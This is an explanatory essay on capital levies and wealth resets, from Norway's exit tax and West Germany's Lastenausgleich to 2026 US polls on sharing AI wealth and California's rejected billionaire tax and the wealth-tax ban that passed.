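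Norway responded by tightening its exit tax, which charges people who emigrate on the rise in value of shares they have not sold. At a rate of 30 per cent, a founder whose shares cost 10 million and are now worth 110 million would owe 30 million on leaving. The charge had a five-year limit, so owners could avoid it by waiting. A few weeks after the wealth tax rise, officials agreed to end that limit and to cover shares that owners transfer to relatives, according to International Business Times' *More Than 30 Norwegian Billionaires Left Norway In 2022*.

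An exit tax is milder than capital controls because it lets the owner leave with her money if she pays the tax. But, as with a levy, anyone who hears of a stricter exit tax before it takes effect has a reason to leave immediately, and some of the Norwegians may have done so. The West German levy included a simpler version, which required an owner who emigrated to pay all her remaining instalments at once.

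People move much more readily when they do not have to leave the country. In 2021 Bø, a municipality of 2,751 people in northern Norway, cut the wealth tax rate for its residents from 0.85 to 0.35 per cent. Cato Institute's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* reports that no more than six wealth-tax payers a year moved there between 2015 and 2019, but 56 came between 2020 and 2022. The underlying study, *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023), estimates that a one-percentage-point cut raises average taxable wealth there by 67 per cent but the number of wealth-tax payers by only 10 per cent. A few very rich arrivals therefore probably account for most of the increase, and Norway as a whole gained nothing from their move.

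Changes in what people declare may matter more than any of this. In Switzerland, where each canton sets its own wealth tax, Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found that a cut of one percentage point in the tax rate raised reported wealth by at least 43 per cent after six years. People moving house explained 24 per cent of the increase and rising house prices another 21 per cent. Extra saving could account for only a small part of the rest. Swiss banks did not report their customers' holdings to the tax office, so Brülhart and colleagues suspect that people already owned much of this wealth but had not declared it.

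In Sweden, banks and brokers did report, and owners looked for other ways to avoid the tax, such as keeping private savings inside a tax-exempt company. If a firm owed 1 million in short-term debts and held 5 million in cash, the tax office accepted 2 million as the firm's working money and taxed the other 3 million as the owner's. Even with such rules, evasion remained common among the richest.

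For Scandinavia, Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that of each dollar a higher tax rate should raise, 54 cents is lost to lower saving, avoidance and evasion, and 22 cents to migration. If the two losses add up, the state keeps about a quarter of the expected revenue. The case for the tax is then weaker than the migration figures alone suggest, and exit taxes would do little about the larger loss. Better reporting would help reduce evasion, but it wouldn't stop people from saving less in response to the tax.

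## What made people accept a reset

Exit taxes and better reporting make a levy harder to escape, but they don't make it seem fair. Supporters of past resets gave four main reasons for accepting one: the gains it took were undeserved, everyone ought to share a common loss, the procedure was fair, or the money would go to a purpose they approved of. People can hold some of these views without the others. In 1948, for example, many West Germans wanted a levy on property but doubted that anyone could carry it out fairly.

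### The survey of November 1948

In November 1948 the American military government in Germany (OMGUS 1948) asked about 1,500 people in its zone, 250 West Berliners and 150 people in Bremen what they thought of a planned Lastenausgleich ("equalisation of burdens"). Support was 74 per cent in the zone, 91 per cent in Berlin and 89 per cent in Bremen. But only 30 per cent of Berliners could explain what the word meant, compared with about three-quarters of people elsewhere.

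Most supporters did not expect to gain. In the zone, 74 per cent of people supported the plan, but only 24 per cent thought they would benefit. Another 32 per cent thought they would have to pay, and some of them must have supported it too, because only 26 per cent of people were not in favour. At least 6 per cent of people, or about a fifth of the expected payers, therefore supported the plan, and the true number was probably higher.

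Many also supported the plan without expecting it to be fair. In the zone, 43 per cent thought nobody could carry it out fairly, so at least 17 per cent both held that view and favoured the plan. More than half still wanted it done immediately.

Only 40 per cent of people in the zone knew that German authorities would draw up the plans. Among those who knew about the programme, 40 per cent wanted the Americans to carry it out and 26 per cent wanted German authorities to. Nearly all of those who preferred the Americans said the military government would be more just and objective, and people who expected to receive money were especially likely to think so. The pollsters worked for the occupiers, so some respondents may have chosen the Americans out of politeness.

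### Gains and losses that nobody had earned

The claimants' main argument was about luck. Hughes, in *Lastenausgleich unter Sozialismusverdacht* ("Equalisation of Burdens under Suspicion of Socialism"), explains that they saw no moral basis for the distribution of wealth at the end of the war. Some people had made immoral profits during and after it, while others had lost their property to bombs, expulsion or hidden inflation through no fault of their own. The claimants wanted to restore the pre-war distribution, which was unequal but which they considered legitimate, and Hughes calls this aim decidedly conservative. On this view, a landlord who had lost three houses deserved far more compensation than a tenant who had lost her furniture.

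Claimants also warned that they might turn radical if nobody helped them. Politicians took the warning seriously because they remembered the 1920s, when hyperinflation had put most of the cost of the First World War on savers and other creditors. Governments had treated their demands for compensation with some contempt, and many of the savers went over to anti-democratic movements, often the Nazis. Part of the support for the Lastenausgleich therefore came from fear of what the claimants might do, which is a weaker basis for a reset than agreement with their claims.

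*Equalization of Burdens Means Equalization of Wealth* (1948), a commentary in the magazine Der Leuchtturm, went further than the claimants. It argued that if the war had cost 80 per cent of the national wealth, everyone should give up 80 per cent of what they had left. By the magazine's account, some owners called this economically unacceptable, or communism, and wanted to pay compensation out of future production. The commentary answered that future production belonged to the people who would do the work. It also argued that sharing the burden would strengthen private property, and that refusing would drive desperate people to communism.

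West Germany's 1952 Equalization of Burdens law let property owners pay the levy over thirty years, which in practice meant out of future income. They accepted the principle that survivors of the war owed something to its victims, and in return they kept their houses and factories.

Officials in Washington found the German argument hard to follow. Hughes explains that Americans tended to assume that any existing distribution of wealth was fair, because people kept or lost property according to their own virtues and abilities, and that anyone who lost a fortune could start again. This view fits poorly with a street where bombs left only one house standing, but it was common in the United States, whose cities had not been bombed.

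Experiments suggest that the distinction between luck and merit also matters outside post-war Germany. The economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked Americans and Norwegians whether to redistribute money between two workers when one had received all of it. Both groups redistributed more when a lottery had picked the winner than when the winner had done more work. Norwegians left less inequality than Americans in both cases. But the participants were dividing small sums between strangers and gave up nothing themselves. An owner whose house escaped the bombs may find it easier to believe that he deserves it, since he has probably also repaired the roof and paid the mortgage.

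### Making up for unequal sacrifice

In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily when people believed that the state had favoured the rich and should make up for it. Neither democracy nor high inequality was enough, in their view. The kind of inequality they consider key is the kind a war can create between a conscript and a factory owner, even if neither is bombed. They collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax over two centuries in twenty countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. The rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose to very high levels in the twentieth and later fell again.

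They distinguish this compensatory argument from two others. One is that the rich can better afford to pay, because a dollar matters less to someone who earns a million. The other is that equal citizens should all pay the same rate. Neither usually prevails over the other, so in normal times the rich pay rates not much higher than everyone else's.

War can lead some supporters of equal tax rates to accept higher rates on the rich. Suppose the army conscripts a carpenter who earned 1,000 a year and pays him 400. The state has in effect taken 60 per cent of his income, and he may be killed. A boot manufacturer who earned 10,000 stays at home and now earns 20,000 because of army orders. A 10 per cent tax on both men looks like equal treatment only if conscription is ignored. A 50 per cent tax on the manufacturer would leave him with the 10,000 he earned before the war. Someone who opposes steep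 taxes in peacetime could support this one because they think the state should treat citizens equally.

The tax rates of the First World War fit this account. Michigan Radio reports that Canada introduced an income tax in 1917 with a top rate of 21.9 per cent and raised it to 72.5 per cent by 1920. France raised its top rate from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1919. Top rates rose less in neutral countries and in those that mobilised fewer troops. Canada and France needed money, but a flatter tax could have raised it, and political debates at the time were full of appeals to shared sacrifice. Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview with Scheve, adds that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Democracies raised taxes on the rich in response to mass mobilisation much more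 than non-democracies did.

The size of government does not explain the rise and fall of top tax rates either. Average tax revenue rose from 9 to 20 per cent of GDP between 1900 and 1950, along with top rates, but then reached 43 per cent while top rates were falling. Scheve and Stasavage think a repeat of the rise in top rates is unlikely because countries with drones and precision weapons no longer need mass armies.

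### Critics, and cases without a war

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, accept that conscripts want the rich to pay, but point out that the rich press for lower taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. Using data on up to 18 countries, they argue that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. On this account, the rich may have been unable to stop the taxes rather than persuaded to accept them.

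The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a ruined country, where sacrifice is widespread and owners are also weak. Canada is a better test because no battles of the First World War damaged its factories. Its rich presumably still had their resources, yet they faced a top tax rate above 70 per cent. That favours the fairness explanation, but Canada is only one country, and politicians can use an argument about fairness to justify what they have the power to do anyway.

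Popular support for high income tax rates also does not guarantee support for a reset such as a capital levy. Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a review from a libertarian think tank, argues that Scheve and Stasavage could have defined what they were explaining more clearly, and concludes that in practice it is marginal rates above 50 per cent. A top rate of that kind takes part of future income, and parliament can lower it later, whereas a capital levy takes wealth that people already have.

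The Lastenausgleich suggests that the compensatory argument can apply to wealth, and to unequal state action other than conscription. In 1946 State Department officials warned that if the Allies imposed a currency reform without equalising the burdens, they would look directly responsible for the resulting injustices. The 1948 reform then spared houses and destroyed savings, so claimants could blame a particular law as well as the war.

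Most peacetime cases involve smaller sums, as with the yearly wealth taxes of Sweden and Norway and the temporary taxes that Iceland and Ireland imposed after the 2008 banking crisis. Taiwan took land from its landlords in 1953 and paid them about a third of its value, at a time when no opposition party could compete for their votes.

The American cancellation of gold clauses is the best counterexample. Congress made it in peacetime, and it removed a claim that could have been worth more than a year's national output. The first of the four reasons, undeserved gains, explains it more easily. Bondholders had lent expecting to get their money back, not hoping that the dollar would lose two-fifths of its gold value. People may also resist losing a gain they have not yet received less than losing something they already hold, though the bondholders did fight the case as far as the Supreme Court.

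### The quarrel over a name

The German Economic Council passed a first equalisation law on 1 December 1948. It taxed property and business stocks to pay for immediate help and for loans to people who had lost their livelihoods. The law also recognised that the war-damaged had a right to compensation, and Hughes notes that this removed the humiliation of taking welfare or alms.

Kenneth Royall, the American Secretary of the Army, told General Clay to veto the German law. Clay protested that a veto would be a political disaster and threatened to resign. Royall gave way on condition that the Germans rename the capital levy a "special tax on property" and remove every link to a general equalisation of burdens. British officials found it extremely embarrassing to make a German parliament rewrite its own law while the Allies were claiming to build a democracy, but they agreed in February 1949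 because they wanted to avoid more delay. The law took effect in August as the Immediate Aid Law.

Apart from an exemption for Allied property, these changes made no real difference to what anyone paid or received. The Germans were baffled and angry. The Economic Council made the changes, then passed a resolution stating that the law was an equalisation law whatever its form.

The dispute over wording suggests that the stated purpose mattered to both sides. Royall and his colleagues feared the principle that a government could take and redistribute wealth. Two years earlier, one senior official had feared that a German levy would become a precedent for one in the United States. Claimants saw payment for a lost farm as something society owed them, and aid as a sign of pity. The idea of such a right was not new. La Lumia and Nachum's *Displacement and Compensation in Germany after the First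 and Second World Wars* follows six applicants, or their heirs, who lost their homes after each war and claimed under both a 1921 law and the 1952 law.

Whether a named purpose made payers more willing is harder to say. In 1948 people most often mentioned refugees and the bombed-out as deserving the money, and West German owners later paid for decades into a fund for those groups. French owners, whose levy mostly went into the general budget, tried to pay as late as they could, but they also gained by waiting because inflation reduced the real value of what they owed.

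### Outside rule or open debate

Some economists think that governments can carry out a levy only with help from outside the democratic process. Eichengreen's example was occupied Japan. The German currency reform also fits, since no German parliament voted on the ten-to-one rate. The reform seems to have had popular support as well, because respondents to the OMGUS survey trusted the Americans to be fair.

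They were trusting the United States, whose government was delaying the plan. In 1946 American advisers had proposed levies of 10 to 90 per cent, payable in instalments, on property and on gains made since 1935. Clay supported the proposal, warning that a harsh currency reform without it would embitter many Germans, and that a German government left to deal with the problem alone would soon have no supporters. An interdepartmental committee in Washington rejected the levies that August, then reversed its decision within weeks. But the War Department remained opposed, and in January 1948 the United States proposed a simpler currency plan that postponed any equalisation indefinitely.

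German experts had their own plan, the Homburg Plan, which combined currency reform with heavy levies due at once. Owners who could not pay could apply for instalments at 4 per cent interest. Needy people who had suffered war damage would have immediately received pensions of up to 1,500 marks a year. Hughes thinks either plan would probably have raised more than the law of 1952, and that an early and generous settlement might have been possible if the State Department had run the occupation. An outside power can impose a reset that elected politicians would avoid, but it can also block one they want, because its officials answer to opinion in their own country.

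The evidence for open debate is how the politics of losers and claimants changed afterwards. West Germans argued over the Lastenausgleich for years in parliament, in the press and through organisations of the war-damaged. In his book on it, Hughes uses the thousands of documents they produced to trace how people who had rejected liberal democracy in the 1930s came to accept parliamentary government and the market economy in the 1950s. Claimants had an official channel for their anger, which the savers of the 1920s had largely lacked. Owners had time to turn a demand for half their property into a charge they could pay from rents and profits.

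Public support was already at 74 per cent before the first law passed, so debate did not create it. However, a survey from 1948 cannot show whether opinion changed over the next four years. The growing economy may have done as much as the debate to reconcile owners to the levy and claimants to what they received. The delay also hurt destitute families, who waited longer for less money.

Each of the two views fits a different instrument. An open vote in advance would have wrecked the currency reform, but the property levy survived four years of argument. On this evidence, an outside power helped the currency reform and mostly hindered the levy, although its order to equalise the burdens put the question before legislators.

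### Polls on sharing AI wealth

Americans in 2026 have answered questions similar to the one OMGUS asked, but about a reset that has not happened. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) interviewed 1,690 adults. It told 849 of them that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69 per cent were in favour. The other 841 read the same sentence with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64 per cent were in favour. With samples of this size, chance could explain the five-point gap.

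Sanders's name mattered more to Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of them supported the plan when it was attributed to an unnamed senator and 48 per cent when it was attributed to Sanders. Among Democrats, 82 per cent supported the unnamed version.

These majorities are weaker than they look. Only 21 per cent strongly supported the unnamed version, while 48 per cent supported it "somewhat", and the poll offered no "not sure" option. Unlike the 1948 pollsters, Verasight did not ask people whether they expected to pay or to receive. Most respondents probably saw themselves as owners of the new fund, not as shareholders who would lose half their stake. The poll is therefore a better measure of approval among those who stand to gain than of whether the losers would accept the change.

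A differently worded question got nearly the opposite result. In a CNBC poll of July 2026, reported by Opinion Today (2026), only 19 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, while 49 per cent thought it inappropriate and 32 per cent were undecided. Leaving out the undecided would raise support only to 28 per cent, so the lack of a "not sure" option in Verasight's poll cannot explain the gap. CNBC asked about companies in general and ownership by the government, whereas Verasight asked about AI companies and a fund that belonged to the public, and either difference could have affected the answers.

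An earlier poll suggests that people accept government ownership more readily in particular cases than in principle. In August 2025 Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 23 per cent of 1,000 registered voters thought significant government ownership of companies appropriate, but 43 per cent favoured the government's deal with Intel, a struggling chipmaker, and 38 per cent opposed it. The pollsters told respondents that Intel was giving up 10 per cent of its stock in return for about $9 billion in grants, so they may have seen the deal as a fair exchange. Respondents also favoured selling the government's shares as quickly as possible, by 43 per cent to 32.

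Support for sharing the money may be wider than support for owning the companies. When Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults tick any of seven policies, the most popular choice, at 39.9 per cent, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans. Only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

*Popularist Public Ownership* (Phillips, 2026) reports a poll that Phillips commissioned from the Center for Strategic Politics, in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Much larger majorities supported public ownership of healthcare and the electricity grid. Phillips writes for a think tank that campaigns for public ownership, and Democratic voters are more receptive to the idea than the country as a whole.

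The largest test also examined how well support holds up when people read opposing arguments. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey of 79 economic policies by CSAIP, a group that promotes sharing the gains from AI. People read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to choose a side, and 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxation, income support or ownership, and CSAIP notes that ownership and taxation were among the least familiar. People also liked policies that made AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. This is close to the compensatory argument that Scheve and Stasavage found in wartime, with a company in the place of the state.

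## Backlash, reversal and legal bans

West German owners argued unsuccessfully against the Lastenausgleich, then paid it. In other countries, people who lost from a reset, or feared they would, organised against it. Some got their property back from a friendly government, and some turned to force. Others won compensation decades later or secured legal bans on new levies.

### Forty acres on the Georgia coast

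In January 1865, with the American Civil War nearly over, the Union general William Sherman met twenty black ministers and church leaders in Savannah, Georgia. Their spokesman, Garrison Frazier, told him that freed people wanted land to work until they could buy it. Four days later Sherman set aside the islands south of Charleston, and abandoned rice fields up to thirty miles inland, for newly freed families. Each family could have up to forty acres. By June about 40,000 people had settled on some 400,000 acres.

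Sherman's order gave freed people only "possessory" titles, which let them occupy the land until Congress decided who owned it. In March 1865 Congress allowed a new agency, the Freedmen's Bureau, to rent out plots of up to forty acres for three years. Tenants could then buy whatever title the United States could convey. This promise was weak because the army had taken over the land when its owners fled, and courts had confirmed very few of the seizures.

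After President Lincoln was murdered in April, his successor, Andrew Johnson, offered most former Confederates a pardon in May that restored all their property except slaves. Owners worth more than $20,000 had to apply to him individually, and he pardoned thousands of them. Oliver Howard, the general who ran the Bureau, tried to exclude the settled land from the pardons, but in September Johnson made him order its return. Howard went to Edisto Island in South Carolina to tell the settlers. A committee of them replied that he had lost only an arm in the war and might forgive the planters, but that a man whom a planter had tied to a tree and whipped could not. Soldiers evicted many families who refused to sign labour contracts with the returning owners. In 1866 Congress offered to sell settlers who had lost their plots twenty acres of government land instead, but this helped few of them.

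The reversal covered the land but did not restore slavery. Emancipation freed about four million people and ended legal ownership claims that had made up close to half of the South's wealth. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, then declared every claim for the loss of a slave void and barred the federal government and the states from paying one. This ban was unusual, because legal bans usually protect owners against a reset.

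Even so, the slaveholding families recovered. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) used census records to compare white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. By 1870 the households that had held more in slaves were much poorer than the others, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and no gap remained between the grandsons by 1940. They suggest that marriages and connections among elite families helped more than inherited skill or business sense.

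Johnson's pardons may have mattered too, but the study cannot show whether they did, because both men in the comparison would normally have kept or recovered their land. It also compares white families only with one another. It does show that a reset can permanently destroy a group of families' largest asset without permanently lowering their social standing.

### Guatemala's land reform and the coup of 1954

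In 1950 about 2 per cent of Guatemala's landholders owned 72 per cent of its farmland, much of it idle. Decree 900, passed in June 1952, allowed President Jacobo Árbenz's government to take uncultivated land from estates larger than about 90 hectares. Estates of up to about 270 hectares were exempt if their owners farmed two-thirds of them. Peasants received plots as property or for life, and paid the state a small share of each harvest. Within two years about 100,000 families, or roughly 500,000 people in a country of three million, had received land.

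Guatemala paid owners in 25-year bonds at 3 per cent interest, based on the value they had declared for tax. Japan had threatened to buy property at its declared value to deter owners from understating it for a levy. Guatemalan owners had made their declarations before anyone proposed to buy at that price, so they bore the penalty for years of understatement all at once. The largest loser was the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower that kept most of its land in reserve. The government offered about $627,000 for the first 234,000 acres or so. In April 1954 the American State Department demanded $15.9 million, about 25 times as much.

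Landowners also went to court. In early 1953, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal against a land seizure, the Guatemalan Congress removed the judges who had voted to hear it. The removals kept the reform moving but gave its opponents a stronger complaint than the price of land.

In August 1953 President Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to overthrow Árbenz. The CIA armed a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, a former colonel, and they crossed into Guatemala from Honduras in June 1954. They won almost no ground, but Guatemalan officers would not fight them because they feared that the United States would invade if the exiles lost. Árbenz ordered the army to arm civilians, the officers refused, and he resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas took power and cancelled the land transfers. By the end of 1956 nearly all the families who had received plots had lost them.

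Historians disagree about how much the land reform caused the coup. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer stressed United Fruit's lobbying and its ties to the administration. The law firm of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had once worked for the company. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), argued that American officials mainly feared communism and were right to think Árbenz was close to Guatemala's small communist party. He quotes the party's leader, José Manuel Fortuny: "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

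The dates support Gleijeses's account. President Truman approved an earlier plan against Árbenz in 1952, before United Fruit had lost any land, and soon called it off. The American Justice Department sued United Fruit under antitrust law within days of Árbenz's fall, which suggests that Washington had not overthrown him mainly to protect the company. Washington did not object to land reform in itself, since it had promoted harsher terms for landlords in Japan.

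Even if fear of communism was the main motive for the coup, the land reform mattered. Communists had helped to write Decree 900, and the village committees that carried it out gave them a following in the countryside for the first time. American officials who worried about communism in Guatemala in 1953 were worrying largely about the land reform. The coup would probably have happened without the company's loss, but it is much harder to say that it would have happened without the reform.

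### France pays the émigrés

In 1792 the French revolutionary government began to confiscate the property of émigrés, the nobles and others who had fled abroad, and sold most of it. Foreign armies restored the Bourbon monarchy in 1814. Although some of Louis XVIII's relatives and friends had lost estates, his constitutional charter of that year declared all property inviolable, including "national" property, the land the Revolution had seized. Former owners got back only what the state had not yet sold.

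The buyers and their heirs numbered in the hundreds of thousands, counting those who had bought Church land. The buyers had paid for their plots, though often in paper money that was losing its value, and many had since resold, divided or built on them. Taking the land back would have meant fighting a large part of the propertied population.

Despite the promise, some royalists went on calling the buyers thieves, and former national land sold for less than similar land with an older title because buyers feared that a later government would return it to its former owners. In 1825, under Charles X, parliament voted to compensate the émigrés with government bonds that had a face value of up to one billion francs. The bonds paid 3 per cent, or at most 30 million francs a year, and the state eventually issued enough of them to pay about 26 million francs a year.

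A family with an approved claim of 100,000 francs received bonds that paid 3,000 francs a year, which it could sell for perhaps 75,000 francs. Officials often had to work out a claim from old records of sales priced in depreciated money, and families who had lost similar estates could get quite different sums.

The buyers paid nothing extra. Taxpayers, most of whom had never owned émigré land, bore the cost, which was about 3 per cent of the state's yearly spending. Liberals pointed out that many of the deputies voting for the law would receive money under it. Some royalists objected that paying in bonds meant accepting the sales as final.

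The second group had understood the law correctly. Once the state had paid for the land, its former owners had little left to claim, and the discount on former national property shrank. A revolution drove out Charles X in 1830, but the bonds and land titles survived. The payment was unfair to taxpayers, but it was probably worth its cost to the hundreds of thousands of people who no longer had to worry about whether their deeds were secure.

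### Returning property in eastern Germany

The communist government of East Germany had taken houses, land and firms for little or no payment. After reunification in 1990, a new German law gave priority to returning them over paying for them. Hauser (2011), in *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche* ("Two German Equalisations of Burdens"), calls this the core of a second Lastenausgleich, though no government used that name.

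An owner who got back the same property kept all of any rise in its value since the seizure. If the property had lost value or carried debts, the law could take that into account in some cases. Owners who could not get their property back received money instead. The state paid 100 per cent of the first 10,000 marks of a loss and 70 per cent of the next 10,000. The rate fell to 15 per cent for the part between 500,000 and three million marks, and to 5 per cent for anything above that. An owner therefore received about 202,000 marks for a loss assessed at one million. If two sisters had each lost a building of that value, and the state had since put a road through one of them, the sister who got her building back would have about five times as much as the other.

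Some former owners had already received compensation in West Germany under the first Lastenausgleich. They could either keep that money or take back the property and repay the compensation without interest. By Hauser's figures, 10,000 marks bought about 1,700 square metres of building land in 1962 and under 160 in 1990. Anyone paid in the 1960s could therefore recover a plot for about a tenth of its 1990 price. By the end of 2001 the authorities had demanded repayment in about 140,000 cases, for a total of about 1.5 billion marks, an average of less than 11,000 marks per case.

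A family that had fled Leipzig might get its house back, but expellees from Silesia and other lost territories generally kept their modest compensation instead. They had received about 23 billion marks under the first scheme, and by 2001 officials had reclaimed only two million marks of that, because Poland and the other states concerned had returned almost no property.

The return of property also had an exception. Owners of the large estates that the Soviet occupiers broke up between 1945 and 1949, before East Germany existed, got money instead of their land. The German government said Moscow had insisted on this in the reunification negotiations, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, later disputed that. The Constitutional Court upheld the exception in 1991.

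Hauser considers the second settlement less systematic and more unequal than the first, and says one could also call it more unjust. Under the first scheme as it stood in 1961, an owner who had lost 10,000 Reichsmarks received 80 per cent, while one who had lost a million received about 6.5 per cent. In 1990 a large owner could recover everything, and the government did not levy western property to pay for it. President Richard von Weizsäcker had suggested drawing on private wealth, but the government relied mostly on ordinary taxes, social insurance contributions and borrowing. Hauser thinks it could at least have charged a progressive levy on the returned houses and firms, so that people who got property back were treated more like those who got money.

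That would have been practical, because the owners were receiving a valuable asset and could have paid from its rents, as West German landlords had done from 1952. But the two cases Hauser compares are partly unlike. The first scheme compensated people for losses from bombing and expulsion, and nobody could give back a house that was rubble or lay in Poland. In 1990 the houses were standing, and the state that had seized them no longer existed. Many people who had bought homes in good faith could keep them, though Hauser notes that private holders, as well as the state, lost property.

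### The billionaire tax in California

Californians voted in November 2026 on Proposition 40, a proposed capital levy. A union of health workers, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed it to replace federal health money that Congress had cut. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the state's neutral guide for voters, explains that billionaires would have paid 5 per cent of their net worth once, in 2027, or spread the payment over five years at extra cost. The tax generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. The state would have had to spend nine-tenths of the proceeds on health care and the rest on schools, food aid and the cost of collecting the tax.

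The reference date was 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, and billionaires who lived in California on that day would have owed the tax. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* describes the date as an attempt to counter the risk that billionaires would leave, and predicts a court challenge to it. Billionaires still had some warning, because the union had made the plan public in the autumn of 2025. Around the turn of the year, newspapers reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had been moving business entities out of the state. Owners of Italian and German property had similar warning in 1919.

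A billionaire who left after 1 January would still have owed the levy, but would have stopped paying California income tax. This explains much of the disagreement over how much the state would gain. The state's roughly 250 billionaires held a combined $2 trillion, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Proposition 40 Could Raise Billions but Poses Serious Tradeoffs*. The union projected revenue of $100 billion, which is 5 per cent of that total. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions", because share prices move and owners would look for ways to pay less. It thought lost income tax would probably come to less than $1 billion a year. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, a voter guide from a conservative research centre at Stanford, reported an estimated net loss of $25 billion after counting the income tax lost from those who left for good.

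These estimates are further apart than they look. If the levy raised $40 billion, the state would end up $25 billion worse off only if the lost income tax were worth $65 billion today, which at a discount rate of 5 per cent means $3.25 billion a year for ever. That is more than three times the $1 billion a year that the state's analysts thought was the most likely to be lost. A loss of $1 billion a year would be worth $20 billion today, so even then the state would have gained if the levy raised more than $20 billion. Estimates from Scandinavia suggest that taxes cause fairly little migration, but they concern yearly taxes and moves between countries, and moving from California to Nevada is much easier than leaving Sweden.

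Hwang (2026), in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, more than ten times what its supporters spent. Brin alone gave over $100 million, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). These sums are enormous for a state ballot, but the $378 million was less than 0.4 per cent of the union's $100 billion figure for the tax. A person worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so a donation of $100 million made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeat by more than two percentage points.

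The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax from early on, as did some groups that normally favour higher public spending, including the state's largest teachers' union. They argued that a single payment would not close a lasting budget gap. In June the union behind the tax offered to cut the rate to 2 per cent. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), an Associated Press report, Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed, and the talks collapsed. Senator Bernie Sanders campaigned for the measure.

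California voters rejected the measure. When the Associated Press called the result on 9 November, the state had counted 5,789,026 votes against (52.9 per cent) and 5,159,356 in favour (47.1 per cent). By 20 November, with counties still completing the count, ABC News put the share against at 52 per cent. The California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026) gives 11 December as the deadline for certified figures.

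### The ban that passed

The opponents had also put their own measures on the ballot, and one, Proposition 42, passed. It amends the state constitution to forbid new state taxes on personal property, which in law means everything people own apart from real estate. The California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* lists business interests, intellectual property and financial assets among the protected property. Existing charges, such as the yearly fee on a car's value, remain. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports that Proposition 42 was ahead by 2.6 points with about 96 per cent of the vote counted when the Associated Press said it was set to pass.

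If the tax had won a majority, Proposition 42 could still have blocked it. The proposition voided any conflicting measure on the same ballot that received fewer yes votes, so the tax needed both a majority and more yes votes than the ban.

The campaign for the ban hardly mentioned billionaires. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 42*, printed in the voter guide, urged people to protect their retirement and life savings. Proposition 40 had generally excluded retirement accounts, but the ban's supporters could reply that the legislature was free to tax them later. Two large unions, one of firefighters and one of police officers, backed the ban on those grounds, although billionaires paid for most of the campaign, some $159 million by the count in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The argument presented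 a tax on about 250 people as a threat to anyone with a pension. It made political use of the credibility problem, since it works only if voters doubt that a levy would stay as narrow as promised.

Proposition 42 also restricts retroactive taxes, which may matter as much as the ban on taxing property. It forbids new state taxes based on something a person did, or a status such as residence, before the tax took effect. The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes* notes an exception for state-declared emergencies. Past reference dates were the main way earlier levies, from the Babylonian refund order to the Lastenausgleich, prevented avoidance. If Californians repealed the property ban but kept this rule, they could pass a levy only by giving owners notice and time to leave.

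Only voters can repeal any of this, through another ballot measure. The union says it will try again in 2028 unless legislators find another way to pay for health care. "That's our plan," its president, Dave Regan, told reporters. Supporters would have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42 as well as approve the tax, without the advantage of the earlier election, which was unusually good for Democrats.

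Brazil's constitutional ban on seizing savings by decree was narrower than California's ban and came eleven years after Brazilians had lived through the Collor freeze. Californians banned a levy that nobody had ever paid. But ABC News reports that on the same day they voted to make permanent a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates on high incomes. Voters may prefer taxing income to taxing property. However, opponents spent far less against these income tax measures, so the results don't show how the wealth tax would have done if its opponents had spent as little.

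### Which resets lasted

The transfers of property in these cases differed in how many people gained, what the losers received and who governed afterwards.

| Transfer | Who gained | What the old owners got | Who governed soon afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French sales of émigré land, from 1792 | Several hundred thousand buyers, with those of Church land | Bonds, in 1825 | Several regimes, then a king bound by a charter | Buyers kept the land |
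| Georgia and Carolina coast, 1865 | About 40,000 settlers | Nothing | A president who pardoned the owners | Mostly undone within two years |
| Japan, 1947–50 | Tenants on over a third of the farmland | Very little after inflation | Elected governments that needed farmers' votes | Lasted |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | About 100,000 families | Bonds at declared tax value | The leader of the exile invasion | Undone by the end of 1956 |
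| East German seizures, 1949–90 | Mainly the state | Little or nothing | A united, market-based Germany | Partly undone |

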